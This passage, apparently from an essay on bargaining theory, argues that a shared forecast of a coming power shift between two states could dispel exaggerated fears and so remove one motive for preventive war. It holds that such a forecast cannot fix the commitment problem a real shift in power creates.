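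If a common forecast shows that a decisive lead is less likely than a trailing state had thought, that state might accept an ordinary split of stakes it had treated as indivisible. If the forecast shows that the lead really would be decisive, the two sides could at least agree on fair odds for a lottery, but the loser of the lottery would still have a reason to fight.

The forecast would remove a preventive motive based on an exaggerated fear. It would not solve the problem created by a real shift in power, because A still could not rely on B to be generous once B was stronger. If the forecast also covered what governments will do, it would only confirm that B will break its promise.
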